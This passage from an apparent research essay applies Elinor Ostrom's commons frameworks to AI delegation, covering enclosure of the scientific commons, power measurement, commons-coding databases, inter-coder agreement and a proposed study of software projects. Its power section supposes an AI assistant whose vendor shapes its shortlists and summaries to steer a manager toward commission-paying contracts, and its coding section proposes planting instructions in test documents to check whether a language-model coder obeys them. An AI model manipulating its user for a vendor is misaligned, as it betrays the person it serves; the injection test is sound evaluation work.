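This grid makes it harder to treat openness or community ownership as a panacea. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes a model that anyone may download from one that a community governs, and warns that pooling only one layer achieves little. If an open model runs on a company's computers and was trained on undisclosed data, the company keeps much of the power.

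But the five layers include only what people use to build and run AI. They leave out recruiters' and officials' time, and a model owned by a cooperative can write just as many job applications as one owned by a company. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for deciding who should control an AI system than for protecting the resources its users deplete.

### What the eight principles leave out

Ostrom's own principles could become a panacea if people treated them as a complete design. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) audits the governance of AI agents against a broader list of 16 functions. The list comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who argued that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its core values. Each of these tasks has four functions. Ruan prefers this list to Ostrom's IAD framework, which Ruan thinks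 concentrates on particular combinations of rules instead of systematically covering what a society needs.

Ruan doesn't score the eight principles against the list, so the comparison here is only a rough illustration. The principles deal with sharing a resource, making and enforcing rules, and settling disputes. None is about preserving values, which on Ruan's list includes education and the socialization of newcomers.

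This comparison depends on accepting Parsons's list. Ruan calls applying the list to AI agents an interpretive heuristic, not a falsifiable claim, and grants that an analysis in Ostrom's tradition might reveal functions missing from the list. Ostrom's frameworks also include norms, one of the ten variables that affect self-organization.

Still, Maine's lobster fishery suggests that the gap in the principles is real. Notching depended on a norm that spread among fishers over many years, and none of the eight principles covers who teaches such a norm to the next generation. This gap may matter even more for AI agents. Ruan checked OpenClaw, a network of independently run AI agents, against a more detailed list of 64 functions, and found evidence for at most 19% of them and nothing that grounded the network's rules in shared values.

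A consultation also relies on a shared norm that people who send a comment mean what it says. When a campaign's AI writes the text and supporters only click "send", some of them may not have read it. Grouping the comments makes them quicker to process but doesn't restore the norm. An analyst who observes the rules in use should therefore also ask which norms those rules rely on and how newcomers learn them.

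### When a uniform rule is better

Diagnosing each case takes time, and harm can continue in the meantime. A small employer can't work through six steps for every vacancy. A uniform rule is easy to write and lets a company know what to expect everywhere it operates. Richard Epstein argues in *Simple Rules for a Complex World* that complex societies need simple rules. Ostrom cites the book when she complains of a preference for simple solutions.

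For severe or irreversible harm, the objection is largely right. A ban on making fake intimate images of real people doesn't require a study of each app first. Diagnosis can support a uniform rule when the harm is much the same everywhere and a mistake can't be undone. For other harms, a uniform rule can set the goal and leave the method open. For example, a law could require every employer to correct wrongful rejections without specifying how to screen applicants. A job site could also diagnose the problem once for thousands of similar employers.

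One can often act first and diagnose afterward. Suppose a harmful practice will last 24 months. A uniform rule would stop half the harm immediately, while six months of diagnosis would produce a rule that stops 80% of it. The uniform rule would prevent 12 months' worth of harm, and the diagnosed rule would prevent 14.4 months' worth (0.8 × 18). If diagnosis took more than nine months, the uniform rule would prevent more. Adopting the uniform rule now and replacing it after six months would prevent 17.4 months' worth, more than either rule alone.

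That calculation assumes that the temporary rule does some good and that people can replace it without lasting damage. In her address *Sustainable Social-Ecological Systems* (2007), Ostrom replied to calls for quick action that imposing simple solutions had often led to worse outcomes than the original problem. Her 2008 article describes such a case in the Turtle Islands of the Philippines, where residents and outside conservationists had spent years developing local limits on collecting turtle eggs. In 2001 a national law banned all collection, but officials couldn't enforce it, and the local rules collapsed. By one preliminary estimate, the share of eggs conserved fell from about 80% to 40% in roughly a year. Before imposing even a temporary rule, officials would need to find out what arrangements it might displace.

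## Power and the critics of institutional analysis

The Turtle Islands ban replaced local rules that had been working, and it also moved a decision from residents to the national government. Critics of Ostrom's frameworks think the analysts who use them focus more on whether a rule works than on who gained the power to make it. *Capturing Critical Institutionalism* (Hall, Cleaver and colleagues, 2014) divides the criticism into three parts: commons researchers treat communities as homogeneous, they avoid politics, and they explain behavior in a way that sociologists find inadequate.

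### Who the rules work for

*Furthering critical institutionalism* (Cleaver and de Koning, 2015) describes a school of thought that grew partly out of Ostrom's work and partly out of disagreement with it. In Ostrom's account, people mostly weigh what they stand to gain and lose, though with limited information and some regard for norms, and they can design rules to solve a shared problem. Critical institutionalists reply that people also act out of habit, emotion and moral belief, and that their place in society limits what they feel able to ask for. They also doubt that people design most institutions for a purpose, and argue that people often piece them together from older arrangements, a process called bricolage. For example, a women's savings group might also collect the village's water charge.

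In a study of village water supply in Zimbabwe, women related to the dominant family could negotiate some flexibility in the rules for using the water point. A poor woman quickly paid fees she couldn't afford because she needed to keep both her access and her reputation. An analyst who checked only whether people paid might conclude that she agreed with the rule. Similarly, if employees fear for their jobs unless they use AI, their use of it is weak evidence that they wanted to delegate.

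Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan (2023) make related criticisms in *The Commons*, a review of the field. They write that researchers have studied how rules affect resources and behavior more than how rules change people's preferences and identities. Researchers have also looked mainly for arrangements that last, and a lasting arrangement can divide the benefits unfairly. In some places, men hold the formal rights to pasture and livestock while women manage and maintain them. The pasture could stay healthy for generations, so a researcher who measured only its condition would judge the arrangement a success. The reviewing-pool model has a similar gap. It represents reviewers as a fixed capacity of 200 items a month, and its surplus doesn't account for the burden on them.

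Political ecologists look beyond the local community to study how wealth, political power and ideas about nature affect who can use a resource. Floriane Clement's *Analysing decentralised natural resource governance* (2010) brings these concerns into Ostrom's work with a "politicised" IAD framework. Clement argued that most commons research had studied cooperation in local communities without considering higher levels of government. The revised framework adds two variables, political-economic context and discourse. The political-economic context affects who holds power. Discourse is the prevailing way of describing a problem, which can make one solution look natural and another unthinkable.

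### A land reform in Vietnam

*Conceptualising context in institutional reforms of land and natural resource management* (Clement and Amezaga, 2013) used this framework to explain a disappointing reform in Vietnam's northern mountains. Many farmers there practiced shifting cultivation, cropping a plot for a while and then leaving it fallow to recover. From 1994, the government pushed to divide "forestry land", which covers 75% of the region, among individual households. It wanted to end shifting cultivation and expected settled farming to be more productive.

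Shifting cultivation did decline, but livelihoods didn't improve. Shorter fallow periods exhausted the soil, and some farmers gave up plots that had been their main source of cash. Officials favored households that could afford to plant trees, so better-off families often got the most accessible land. Poorer families lost shared grazing and places to gather forest products.

The original IAD framework can explain much of this. The land was steep and infertile, which made individual plots a poor choice, and the new titles conflicted with local rules for shared use. On this account, the government chose an unsuitable institution, and the obvious remedy is to let communities hold the land in common.

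However, the Communist Party's leadership had identified very similar causes of failure in 1989, when it concluded that officials were copying lowland policies without understanding the uplands. Clement and Amezaga argue that the government repeated the mistake because the reform suited other interests. Subsidies for planting trees went largely to state forestry bodies, and settled households made it easier to control ethnic minorities and border areas. Officials and international lenders also described shifting cultivation as backward and destructive. The 1993 Land Law classed fallow land as "unused", which made fields that farmers were resting look wasted.

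Because poor fit is only part of the new explanation, giving land to communities may not solve the problem. An official told the researchers in 2006, "It is easier to allocate land to communities," because that required talking only to the village head. Clement and Amezaga expected the government to hand over responsibilities without much power to decide, and expected poor families to gain less than supporters hoped.

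Their evidence comes from a year and a half in Vietnam and interviews with 80 farmers, 21 local and provincial officials and 36 people involved in national policy. It makes mixed motives credible, but it can't show how the reform would have gone without them. The forecast about communities was also untested, since communities and other organizations held less than 7% of the forestry land in 2010.

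### The reply from within the tradition

Ostrom's colleagues largely accepted the addition. Cole and McGinnis reprint Clement's article in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy* and write that analysts can integrate unequal power and policy discourse into the core IAD framework. Their account of linked action situations suggests that an analyst who finds that someone has little control can look for the decision that caused this. In Vietnam, the analyst would trace the farmer's lack of control to the ministry's budget.

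Ostrom had also partly allowed for these concerns. She distinguished material rewards from the value people place on them, which can include pride or shame. Agrawal and colleagues describe the SES framework as partly her response to critics who stressed politics, culture and justice. The framework includes a variable for social, economic and political settings, though Clement and Amezaga find it too coarse for studying power.

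The reply shows that the frameworks can accommodate power, but an analyst can still go through all seven parts of an action situation without asking why participants want what they want. After finding out who could change a rule, an analyst using the diagnostic sequence for AI delegation could reduce this risk by also asking what those actors stand to lose by changing it.

Cleaver and de Koning acknowledge that policymakers struggle to use the critics' complex analyses. One researcher tried to map the institutions of an entire river basin, found the task unworkable, and followed the water instead. Clement and Amezaga cite scholars who object that political ecologists assume in advance that politics is the cause. Wang, Lam and Lorenzo (2024), in *A Synthesis of Rational Choice and Critical Urban Commons Debates*, argue that the rational choice and critical schools can learn from each other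 in research on cities.

### Measuring who has power

New technology can shift power even when no written rule changes. Cleaver and de Koning give the example of irrigation canals. Any farmer can divert water from an earth channel with a bank of mud, but a concrete channel needs a gate, and probably an official gatekeeper to operate it.

Ostrom (2005) defines a participant's power in a situation as the range of outcomes at stake multiplied by the participant's degree of control over them. Suppose a charity's manager chooses an electricity contract each year from offers that cost between $4,000 and $10,000, a range of $6,000. If the manager compares every offer and decides alone, control is 1 and the manager's power is $6,000.

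The charity then has an AI assistant compare the offers and recommend one. The manager still has sole authority to sign but has time to check the offers in only one year out of ten. In the other nine, the manager signs what the assistant recommends. If the vendor decides how the assistant ranks offers, the manager's control falls to 0.1 and the vendor's rises to 0.9.

| | Range of outcomes | Control | Power |
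| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager before delegation | $6,000 | 1 | $6,000 |
| Manager after delegation | $6,000 | 0.1 | $600 |
| Vendor after delegation | $6,000 | 0.9 | $5,400 |

These figures describe what the manager does in practice. Ostrom defines total control by the actions a person can take, and the manager can still check every offer every year. An analyst who relied on the job description would therefore conclude that the manager's power was still $6,000.

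The measure can also miss control over the agenda. Suppose the assistant shows the manager only three contracts, costing between $7,000 and $7,500, from suppliers that pay the vendor a commission. The manager studies them carefully and chooses freely. In that situation the manager has full control over a range of $500, and the vendor appears only if the analyst adds the earlier situation in which somebody made the shortlist.

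Ostrom recognized that control of the agenda can decide an outcome. One of her examples is a committee chair who sets the order in which members vote on a bill, an amendment and the status quo. If a majority prefers the amendment to the bill, the bill to the status quo, and the status quo to the amendment, whichever option the chair holds back for the final vote wins, so the chair can get any of the three results without voting.

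Shaped preferences are harder to capture. Cleaver and de Koning, drawing on the political theorist Steven Lukes, describe the least visible form of power as the power to affect what people find acceptable. Suppose the assistant's summaries describe the $7,500 contract as the responsible choice year after year, until the manager would pick it even from the full list. The manager now has full control over the full range, so Ostrom's measure gives $6,000, yet the vendor gets the result it wanted. A researcher could look for this by comparing managers who use assistants from different vendors. A difference in their choices wouldn't prove manipulation, because one assistant might have given better reasons.

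### AI as enclosure

Many people, each sending a few reports, overloaded curl's maintainers. Political ecologists would also ask whether a few companies are taking something that many people made. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) argues that they are, and compares AI with the enclosure of English common land from roughly the 1600s to the 1800s.

A local lord usually owned the common, but members of the community had rights to graze animals, gather firewood and farm on a small scale. Wealthy landowners then enclosed the land, bringing it under exclusive ownership and marking it off with hedges and ditches. Many commoners lost their livelihoods and eventually became factory workers. Williams therefore rejects Hardin's account of why these commons disappeared and says they were stolen. Williams concedes that commoners had been desperately poor, that some communities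 consented to enclosure, and that the promised gains sometimes came.

The scientific literature is also a commons in Williams's sense. Researchers produce it largely outside the market and decide through peer review what to add. People have always made money from shared culture, for example by filming Sherlock Holmes stories, but nobody could exploit all of it at once. AI companies now can, and they have no practical way to ask all the authors for permission.

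*The Decline of the Digital Commons* (Stalder, 2026) traces the idea of a digital commons to the late 1990s and says that people with very different politics adopted it, from supporters of free markets to opponents of capitalism. Stalder argues that this ambiguity let digital capitalism partly absorb the commons in the 2010s. People still went on sharing and collaborating, but AI now threatens many of those everyday practices too.

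The comparison with England is strongest on gains and consent. Williams cites research finding that training data would be the most expensive part of a large language model if companies had to pay people to produce it. AI companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, while the largest payment to authors so far is a settlement of about $1.5 billion. Williams infers that the data account for most of the models' value, but that doesn't follow from what the data would cost to produce. If a model is worthless without either the data or the engineering, neither has a fixed share of its value. Authors could still have a fair claim to more than they have received.

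The comparison is weakest on access. A commoner who lost the pasture had nowhere to graze a cow, whereas a scientist can still read every paper a company has trained on. Williams accepts that the existing commons are untouched in a narrow sense. AI has also added to the literature, including many new results in mathematics. Williams answers that scholars mostly don't work for profit while AI companies seek fortunes, but the companies' motives don't determine whether scholars are worse off.

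Williams also argues that AI damages the social system that maintains the commons, as enclosure destroyed the commoners' way of life. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models, and the preprint site arXiv has limited how often people may submit. More than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles appeared in 2025. This damage is serious, but it is closer to the overuse of Hardin's pasture than to enclosure, because AI lets more people contribute than reviewers can handle, whereas landowners shut commoners out.

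Agrawal and colleagues note that barbed wire made it practical to privatize land in the American West. By analogy, private chats with AI assistants could be fencing off new knowledge that programmers would once have posted on Stack Overflow, because the AI company may be able to learn from the chats while other programmers can't.

### Two readings and their remedies

Limiting use, as arXiv has done, is the natural remedy when many people overuse a resource, but if a few companies are taking it, the remedy is to change their terms, for example by making them pay or give something back. Williams mentions a precedent in free software, the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and alter a program but requires versions that people distribute to carry the same license. In a keynote for the session *Sustaining Digital Commons* (2026), Stalder proposes asking "Open for whom?" instead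 of choosing between open and closed. A site might stay free for readers while setting conditions for AI companies. That could also help with running costs, since Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, list financial burdens among the strains that AI puts on shared content. But courts may decide that companies can train on the material without permission.

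Both things can happen at once, to different resources. Paying authors wouldn't reduce the number of papers waiting for review, and limiting submissions wouldn't get authors paid.

In the reviewing pool, the choice of remedy can depend on the market for AI. Suppose contributors no longer spend effort on an item and only pay an AI vendor to prepare it, which costs the vendor 0.1. If vendors compete, the price falls to 0.1, but a single vendor can charge about 9.9, just under the 10 that a review is worth.

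| Market for AI | Quota of two items each | Submissions | Vendors' profit | Contributors' surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competing vendors | No | 19,800 | 0 | 20 |
| Competing vendors | Yes | 200 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Single vendor | No | 200 | 1,960 | 20 |
| Single vendor | Yes | 200 | 1,960 | 20 |

With competing vendors and no quota, contributors waste nearly all the value of the reviews on running costs. A quota saves that value. The single vendor's price is high enough to end the overuse without a quota, but the vendor keeps almost all the gain, as a landowner could by enclosing an overgrazed pasture and charging for grazing. Adding a quota to the monopoly achieves nothing, and breaking up the monopoly without a quota would raise submissions to 19,800, so contributors need both competition and a quota. Reviewers receive nothing in any row unless somebody pays them.

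Actual markets fall between these extremes, and a vendor that sells one model for thousands of purposes can't set a price for a single reviewing pool. But the example suggests what evidence to collect.

| Evidence | Overuse by many | Taking by a few |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits | Users compete away most of the gain, and vendors earn little from it | Vendors keep large profits |
| Exit | People could go back to the old way of working if everyone did | They couldn't, because what they relied on is gone or somebody else controls it |
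| Rule-making | Those who maintain the resource can set limits that work | Vendors set the terms, or can block or cancel out the limits |

By these tests, curl's trouble looks mostly like overuse. The maintainers could change their own rules and felt relief within days of suspending reports in July. Scientific papers are a mixed case, because their authors have little say over how companies train models but have kept their access to the literature.

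People may keep using AI only because everyone else does, as in the original reviewing-pool model, so the evidence on exit needs careful reading. Asking contributors whether they would give up AI if the others did too would reveal more than counting subscriptions.

Researchers could use a platform-wide limit to test benefits and rule-making together. If GitHub capped pull requests across all its projects, they could see whether contributors spent less on AI or whether vendors raised their prices and kept the savings.

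## Comparing many cases of AI delegation by systematic coding

Most of the evidence on delegated work so far comes from a few cases, such as curl, which are often known because something went wrong. Ostrom's group had a similar problem in the 1980s. Many researchers had described fisheries, forests and canals, but they had asked different questions and used different terms. So the group wrote one list of questions and answered them for every case study. Social scientists call this coding, and they call the list, with its definitions and permitted answers, a codebook.

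### Three databases of the commons

The first result was the common-pool resource (CPR) database. Ostrom and her colleagues had hoped to find specific rules that the long-lasting arrangements shared, but they found only general features, which is why her eight design principles are broad.

The CPR coders worked from other people's reports, but the forestry network IFRI (International Forestry Resources and Institutions) has collected its own data since 1992. Its partners in 11 countries use the same questions when they visit forests and can return later to measure change. SESMAD, the Social-Ecological Meta-Analysis Database, lets outside researchers propose new cases and variables. It also stores theories, and its entry for the design principles links to supporting studies.

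The sizes below come from the supplement to *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* and date from about 2016.

| Database | Cases | Variables | Public access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPR | 87 | About 600 | Cases |
| IFRI | 233 | More than 600 | Codebook only |
| SESMAD | 9 public cases | 125 | Cases and definitions |

### Testing the principles one at a time

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covers 91 studies that evaluated Ostrom's design principles, some without naming them. Two coders rated each study's support for the principles from 1 to 5 and kept the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73, but the nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from abstract argument rather than from cases that contradicted the principles.

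They also coded 77 individual cases. They counted a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term environmental management, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown. They split three of the principles in two, which made eleven. Coders entered 1 for a principle if the text showed it was present and 0 if the text showed it was absent, and left it blank if the text didn't cover it or was unclear.

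A case supports a principle if it succeeded with the principle present or failed with the principle absent. The table gives six of the eleven results. Its last column, which is not in the review, gives the ratio someone would get by ignoring the principle and calling every case a success.

| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Supporting cases per opposing case | Ratio from always guessing success |
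| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 | 3.2 |
| Benefits match what users put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 | 1.2 |
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| Users help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

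The presence of accountable monitors separates successes from failures very well. The presence of nested enterprises barely does, because most of the failures had them too, and this was the only principle whose link with success was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A database can easily lose such differences. SESMAD's entry for Cox and colleagues labels both user boundaries and resource boundaries "support", although their ratios were 5.3 and 2.2.

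The table also shows how much information was missing. Only 22 of the 77 cases could be used to test whether benefits matched contributions.

### Testing combinations

The principles may work only together. Monitoring, for instance, may achieve little if nobody can penalize rule-breakers. *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) therefore recoded 69 of the same cases: 25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries. It also set a stricter standard for success, requiring that the resource had not deteriorated and that the users had no serious problems with conflict or trust.

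The 39 successful cases averaged 8.7 of the eleven principles, and the 30 unsuccessful ones averaged 4.3. Cases with ten or eleven principles seem to have nearly always succeeded. Baggio and colleagues write that all of them did, but their table gives success rates of 86% for irrigation and 83% for forestry among cases with more than nine.

They used qualitative comparative analysis to find out which combinations of features mattered. This method represents each case as a list of features that are present or absent, then identifies the shortest combinations that go with an outcome. If every case with A and B succeeds, with or without C, then C is left out of the combination.

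The method requires data on all eleven principles, which only 27 cases had. Eleven yes-or-no principles allow 2,048 combinations, so nearly all combinations had no case. Baggio and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 69 cases, first treating every principle with missing data as absent and then as present, so any result found both times doesn't depend on the missing data.

No single principle was enough for success. Two principles stood out across all three kinds of resource: rules that fit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to what users put in. Graduated sanctions further improved the odds of success. These results are a reason to doubt that a software project would gain much by adopting just one of the eight proposals from Baltes and colleagues, though nobody has tested this.

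Differences between types of resource are less certain. Accountable monitors seemed to matter less in fisheries than in forestry or irrigation, but information on monitors was missing for 13 of the 20 fisheries. Six of the other seven had accountable monitors and one didn't, so the true share of fisheries with them could be anywhere from 30% to 95%.

### How coding can mislead

The two studies aren't independent tests, because Baggio and colleagues reused most of the earlier cases. Those cases were also limited to ones that somebody had chosen to study and had described in enough detail to code. Epstein, Villamayor-Tomas and Schoon point out in *Institutional analysis* that most of the cases behind the theory involve a local community using a single resource in relative isolation. Such cases are a poor match for AI delegation, where one person's agents can submit work to hundreds of projects.

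A more basic problem is that coders usually learn about the rules and the outcome from the same text. Suppose 50 communities succeeded, 50 failed, and half of each group had a monitoring rule. An author explaining a success is more likely to mention the rule. If authors mention it in 80% of the successes that had it and 40% of the failures that had it, and coders record an unmentioned rule as absent, they will find the rule in 20 successes and 10 failures. Monitoring will look twice as common among successes even though it made no difference. Leaving the entry blank when the text doesn't mention the rule, as Cox and colleagues did, avoids this error, but the remaining cases may be unusual.

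An analyst can also mistake a response to a problem for its cause. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community-managed forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition. The researchers concluded that villagers were more likely to hire guards when their forest was already in trouble. Similarly, if a software project limits submissions because its reviewers are overwhelmed, an analyst could wrongly conclude that the limit caused the overload.

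Even "success" has no agreed definition. Barnett and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Success in the Commons*, note that an outcome can be a success for some people in a case but not for others, and that social success can come at the expense of ecological success. If a software project stops accepting contributions from strangers, its reviewers may be pleased, but newcomers can no longer start contributing.

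Yes-or-no codes also hide differences between cases. Cumming, Epstein and colleagues (2020) write in *Advancing understanding of natural resource governance* that "local autonomy" can describe both a community that acts alone and one that gets substantial outside help. They also criticize researchers for choosing and defining variables ad hoc, which leaves studies with little in common to compare.

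### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people read the same case and give different answers, the codebook may be unclear. In *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons*, Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues (2016) compare the methods of the team behind the 69 cases with recommended practice. The recommended order is to code a sample, measure agreement, rewrite unclear definitions, and only then code everything. The team generally assigned three coders to each case, but it checked agreement only informally at first and ran the formal test after the coding was done. Some of its cases were a single paragraph in a longer document, or sentences scattered through one.

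Some of the new codes also differed from the original ones. Baggio and colleagues took these differences as a sign that the field needs better guidelines, not as proof that either team was wrong.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two coders give the same answer. This can look impressive when a feature is rare, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

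*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder says "yes". The table applies the formula to invented codes for 100 software projects.

| | Project requires disclosure of AI use | Project has graduated sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both coders say yes | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
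| Both say no | 50 | 88 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.505 | 0.870 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

For disclosure, each coder says "yes" 45% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and kappa is 0.395/0.495, or about 0.80. For sanctions, each says "yes" 7% of the time, and chance alone would produce 87% agreement. The coders agreed on only two of the 12 projects in which either saw graduated sanctions. Reporting only an average agreement rate of 90% would hide this, so researchers should report kappa for each variable.

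Agreement doesn't make a code correct. Two coders can share a misunderstanding, and both can accurately record a rule that nobody follows.

### Coding the rules of software projects

Researchers have begun to code digital communities in a similar way. *From Collaboration to Regulation* covers PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three open-source projects that provide tools for building AI. The researchers collected 109 governance documents, sorted their contents into 17 themes under Ostrom's seven types of rule, and traced changes through 1,754 saved edits up to the end of 2024.

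Only 265 changes to the rules were substantive. Nearly half (120) refined an existing procedure, for example by specifying how soon a reviewer should respond. Rules for everyday work generally appeared first, and rules about who holds which role came later and changed less often.

The dates are not fully reliable, because projects sometimes wrote down what they were already doing. PyTorch's 2019 governance document, for instance, described an operating structure with people already in its positions, so an analyst who compared the project before and after that date could place the change too late. The researchers settled their disagreements through discussion, which is a reasonable way to reach a final code but doesn't show how often they had agreed beforehand.

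Three projects are too few to show what is typical. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares the first and latest versions of governance files from 637 projects. The study used software to extract who each rule applied to, what it covered and whether it permitted, advised or required the action. On average, the files went from 3.46 to 3.95 kinds of role and from 3.86 to 4.46 kinds of action. Later files were longer, but a smaller increase remained after correcting for length.

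These results describe project documents written between 2014 and 2022, mostly before generative AI. They don't show that founders gave up control, since a founder can publish a detailed constitution and still make every decision. In more than half of the projects, the two versions dated from the same day. The share of actions concerning individual choices fell by 6.1 percentage points according to the study's text, but its table gives a fall of 0.6 points that could easily be zero.

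The reported agreement also appears to contain an error. Two coders classified 50 actions and agreed on 82% of them, with a stated kappa of 0.92. Ordinary kappa can't exceed the observed agreement, because correcting for chance can only lower it. Either at least one figure is wrong or the researchers used a different measure.

### A proposed study of AI delegation

None of the studies described here provides a comparable dataset for AI delegation, so the following design is an untested proposal. It is limited to software projects because they keep public records. Studying journals or hospitals would require separate samples.

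Each case is one pool of reviewers and everyone who submits work to it. Researchers would record each case's condition monthly from January 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so that the record covers both the arrival of AI and any later rule changes.

To select cases, researchers would list every public project that received at least 20 proposed changes a month from outsiders in 2022, then draw 300 at random. The curl project would be included only if it were drawn. The 2022 list would include projects that have since closed or collapsed, which a list of today's active projects would leave out.

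**Variables.** The twelve below draw on the IAD framework, the design principles and the variables that affect self-organization.

| Variable | What coders record | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers | How many people reviewed work | Platform records |
| Contributors | How many people submitted work | Platform records |
| Checking effort | Minutes to check a typical submission | Timed sample |
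| AI use | Share of submissions prepared with AI | Anonymous survey |
| Dependence | Whether reviewers need the software for their own work | Survey |
| Entry | Open, by approval or closed | Rules and sampled submissions |
| Limits | None, a quota or a cap on open items | Rules and sampled submissions |
| Disclosure | Not required, requested or required | Rules and sampled submissions |
| Rewards and charges | None, payment to contributors or a charge | Rules and payment records |
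| Monitoring | Nobody, reviewers, the platform or software | Rules and interviews |
| Penalties | None, a single penalty or graduated penalties | Rules and sampled violations |
| Rule-making | The owner, reviewers or contributors as well | Rules and records of past changes |

For the last seven, coders would record the written rule and the practice separately. They would also distinguish "the project has no such rule" from "the documents don't mention one". Two people would code each case, after a trial on 20 projects to find the definitions that produce low kappas.

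A separate team would calculate the outcomes from platform records, and the people coding the rules wouldn't see them. Suitable measures include the typical wait for a human decision, the share of reviewers still active a year later, the share of accepted changes that the project soon has to undo, and the number of newcomers whose work gets accepted. Counting newcomers prevents a project that shuts them out from being rated an unqualified success. The number of submissions is a poor outcome measure for a study of submission caps, because a cap reduces it by design.

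**Comparison.** Suppose the typical wait rises from 10 days to 16 in projects that adopted a cap after AI arrived. A simple before-and-after comparison suggests the cap did harm. If the wait rose from 10 days to 22 in similar projects without a cap, the cap apparently saved six days:

(22 − 10) − (16 − 10) = 6

This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The example of the Indian forest guards shows why that may be false, since projects in the most trouble may be the first to adopt a cap. It would be better to compare the early adopters with projects whose waits were growing just as fast but that adopted the same cap some months later.

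Even 300 cases are few for this many variables, since twelve yes-or-no variables would allow 4,096 combinations. Researchers should choose a handful of comparisons before they see the outcomes, or they will almost certainly find some combination that fits by chance.

### Language models as coders

Reading every version of the rules for 300 projects would take people a long time. A language model could do much of the reading, but that would itself be a case of AI delegation, and the accuracy of the dataset would depend partly on the model's work.

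Overall accuracy is a poor test here, for the same reason that raw agreement is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents contain a cap on submissions. A model finds 90 of them but also reports a cap in 5% of the other 900. It is right 94.5% of the time, yet 45 of the 135 caps it reports don't exist. If researchers know both error rates, they can correct the total:

(0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

This recovers the true share of 10% but doesn't identify which 45 reports are false. It also fails if the model makes more mistakes on failing projects, whose documents may be older or messier.

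To measure the error rates, two people should code a random sample of documents without seeing the model's answers, and settle their differences before comparing their codes with the model's. For a rare rule such as a cap, they also need extra documents in which the model reported the rule, because a random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 caps. The model should quote the passage behind each code so that a person can check it quickly.

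Researchers should test famous cases separately. A model may have learned from news stories that curl's reviewers were overwhelmed, which could influence how it codes curl's rules. Researchers can remove names and outcomes, then check whether putting them back changes the codes. They should also plant instructions in some test documents to see whether the model follows them instead of coding them, since many projects now keep files addressed to AI agents.

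Running the same model twice can reveal inconsistent answers, but it can't replace a second coder because both runs may repeat the same mistake. Using a second model from another company helps somewhat, though in earlier evidence on forecasting, different models also shared many errors.

### What the dataset could not settle

Some changes reach every case at once. For example, AI coding agents improved sharply in November 2025, so a project that changed its rules that month would have been affected by both changes. Comparing it with projects that kept their old rules helps only if the new agents affected both groups similarly. If people used the new agents mainly on popular projects, and those were also the projects adopting caps, the data couldn't separate the effect of the caps from the effect of the agents.

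Cases also influence each other. Suppose two projects each receive 100 submissions a month, and one adopts a cap that cuts its total to 80. If the other 20 go to the second project, comparing the two shows a difference of 40, twice the reduction at the first project, although together they still receive 200. Researchers could look for such shifts by tracking where contributors go, if people use the same account everywhere.

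Projects also copy rules from one another. If 50 projects adopt Vouch and share one list of approved contributors, their results may reflect the quality of that list. Counting them as 50 independent tests would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Finally, some of the largest worries about AI delegation concern a single case, the world as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose influence over the economy and the state worldwide, and there is no second world economy without AI to use as a comparison. Researchers could compare countries that delegate more with countries that delegate less, but these are not independent cases, because the countries trade and compete with each other and often buy AI from the same companies.
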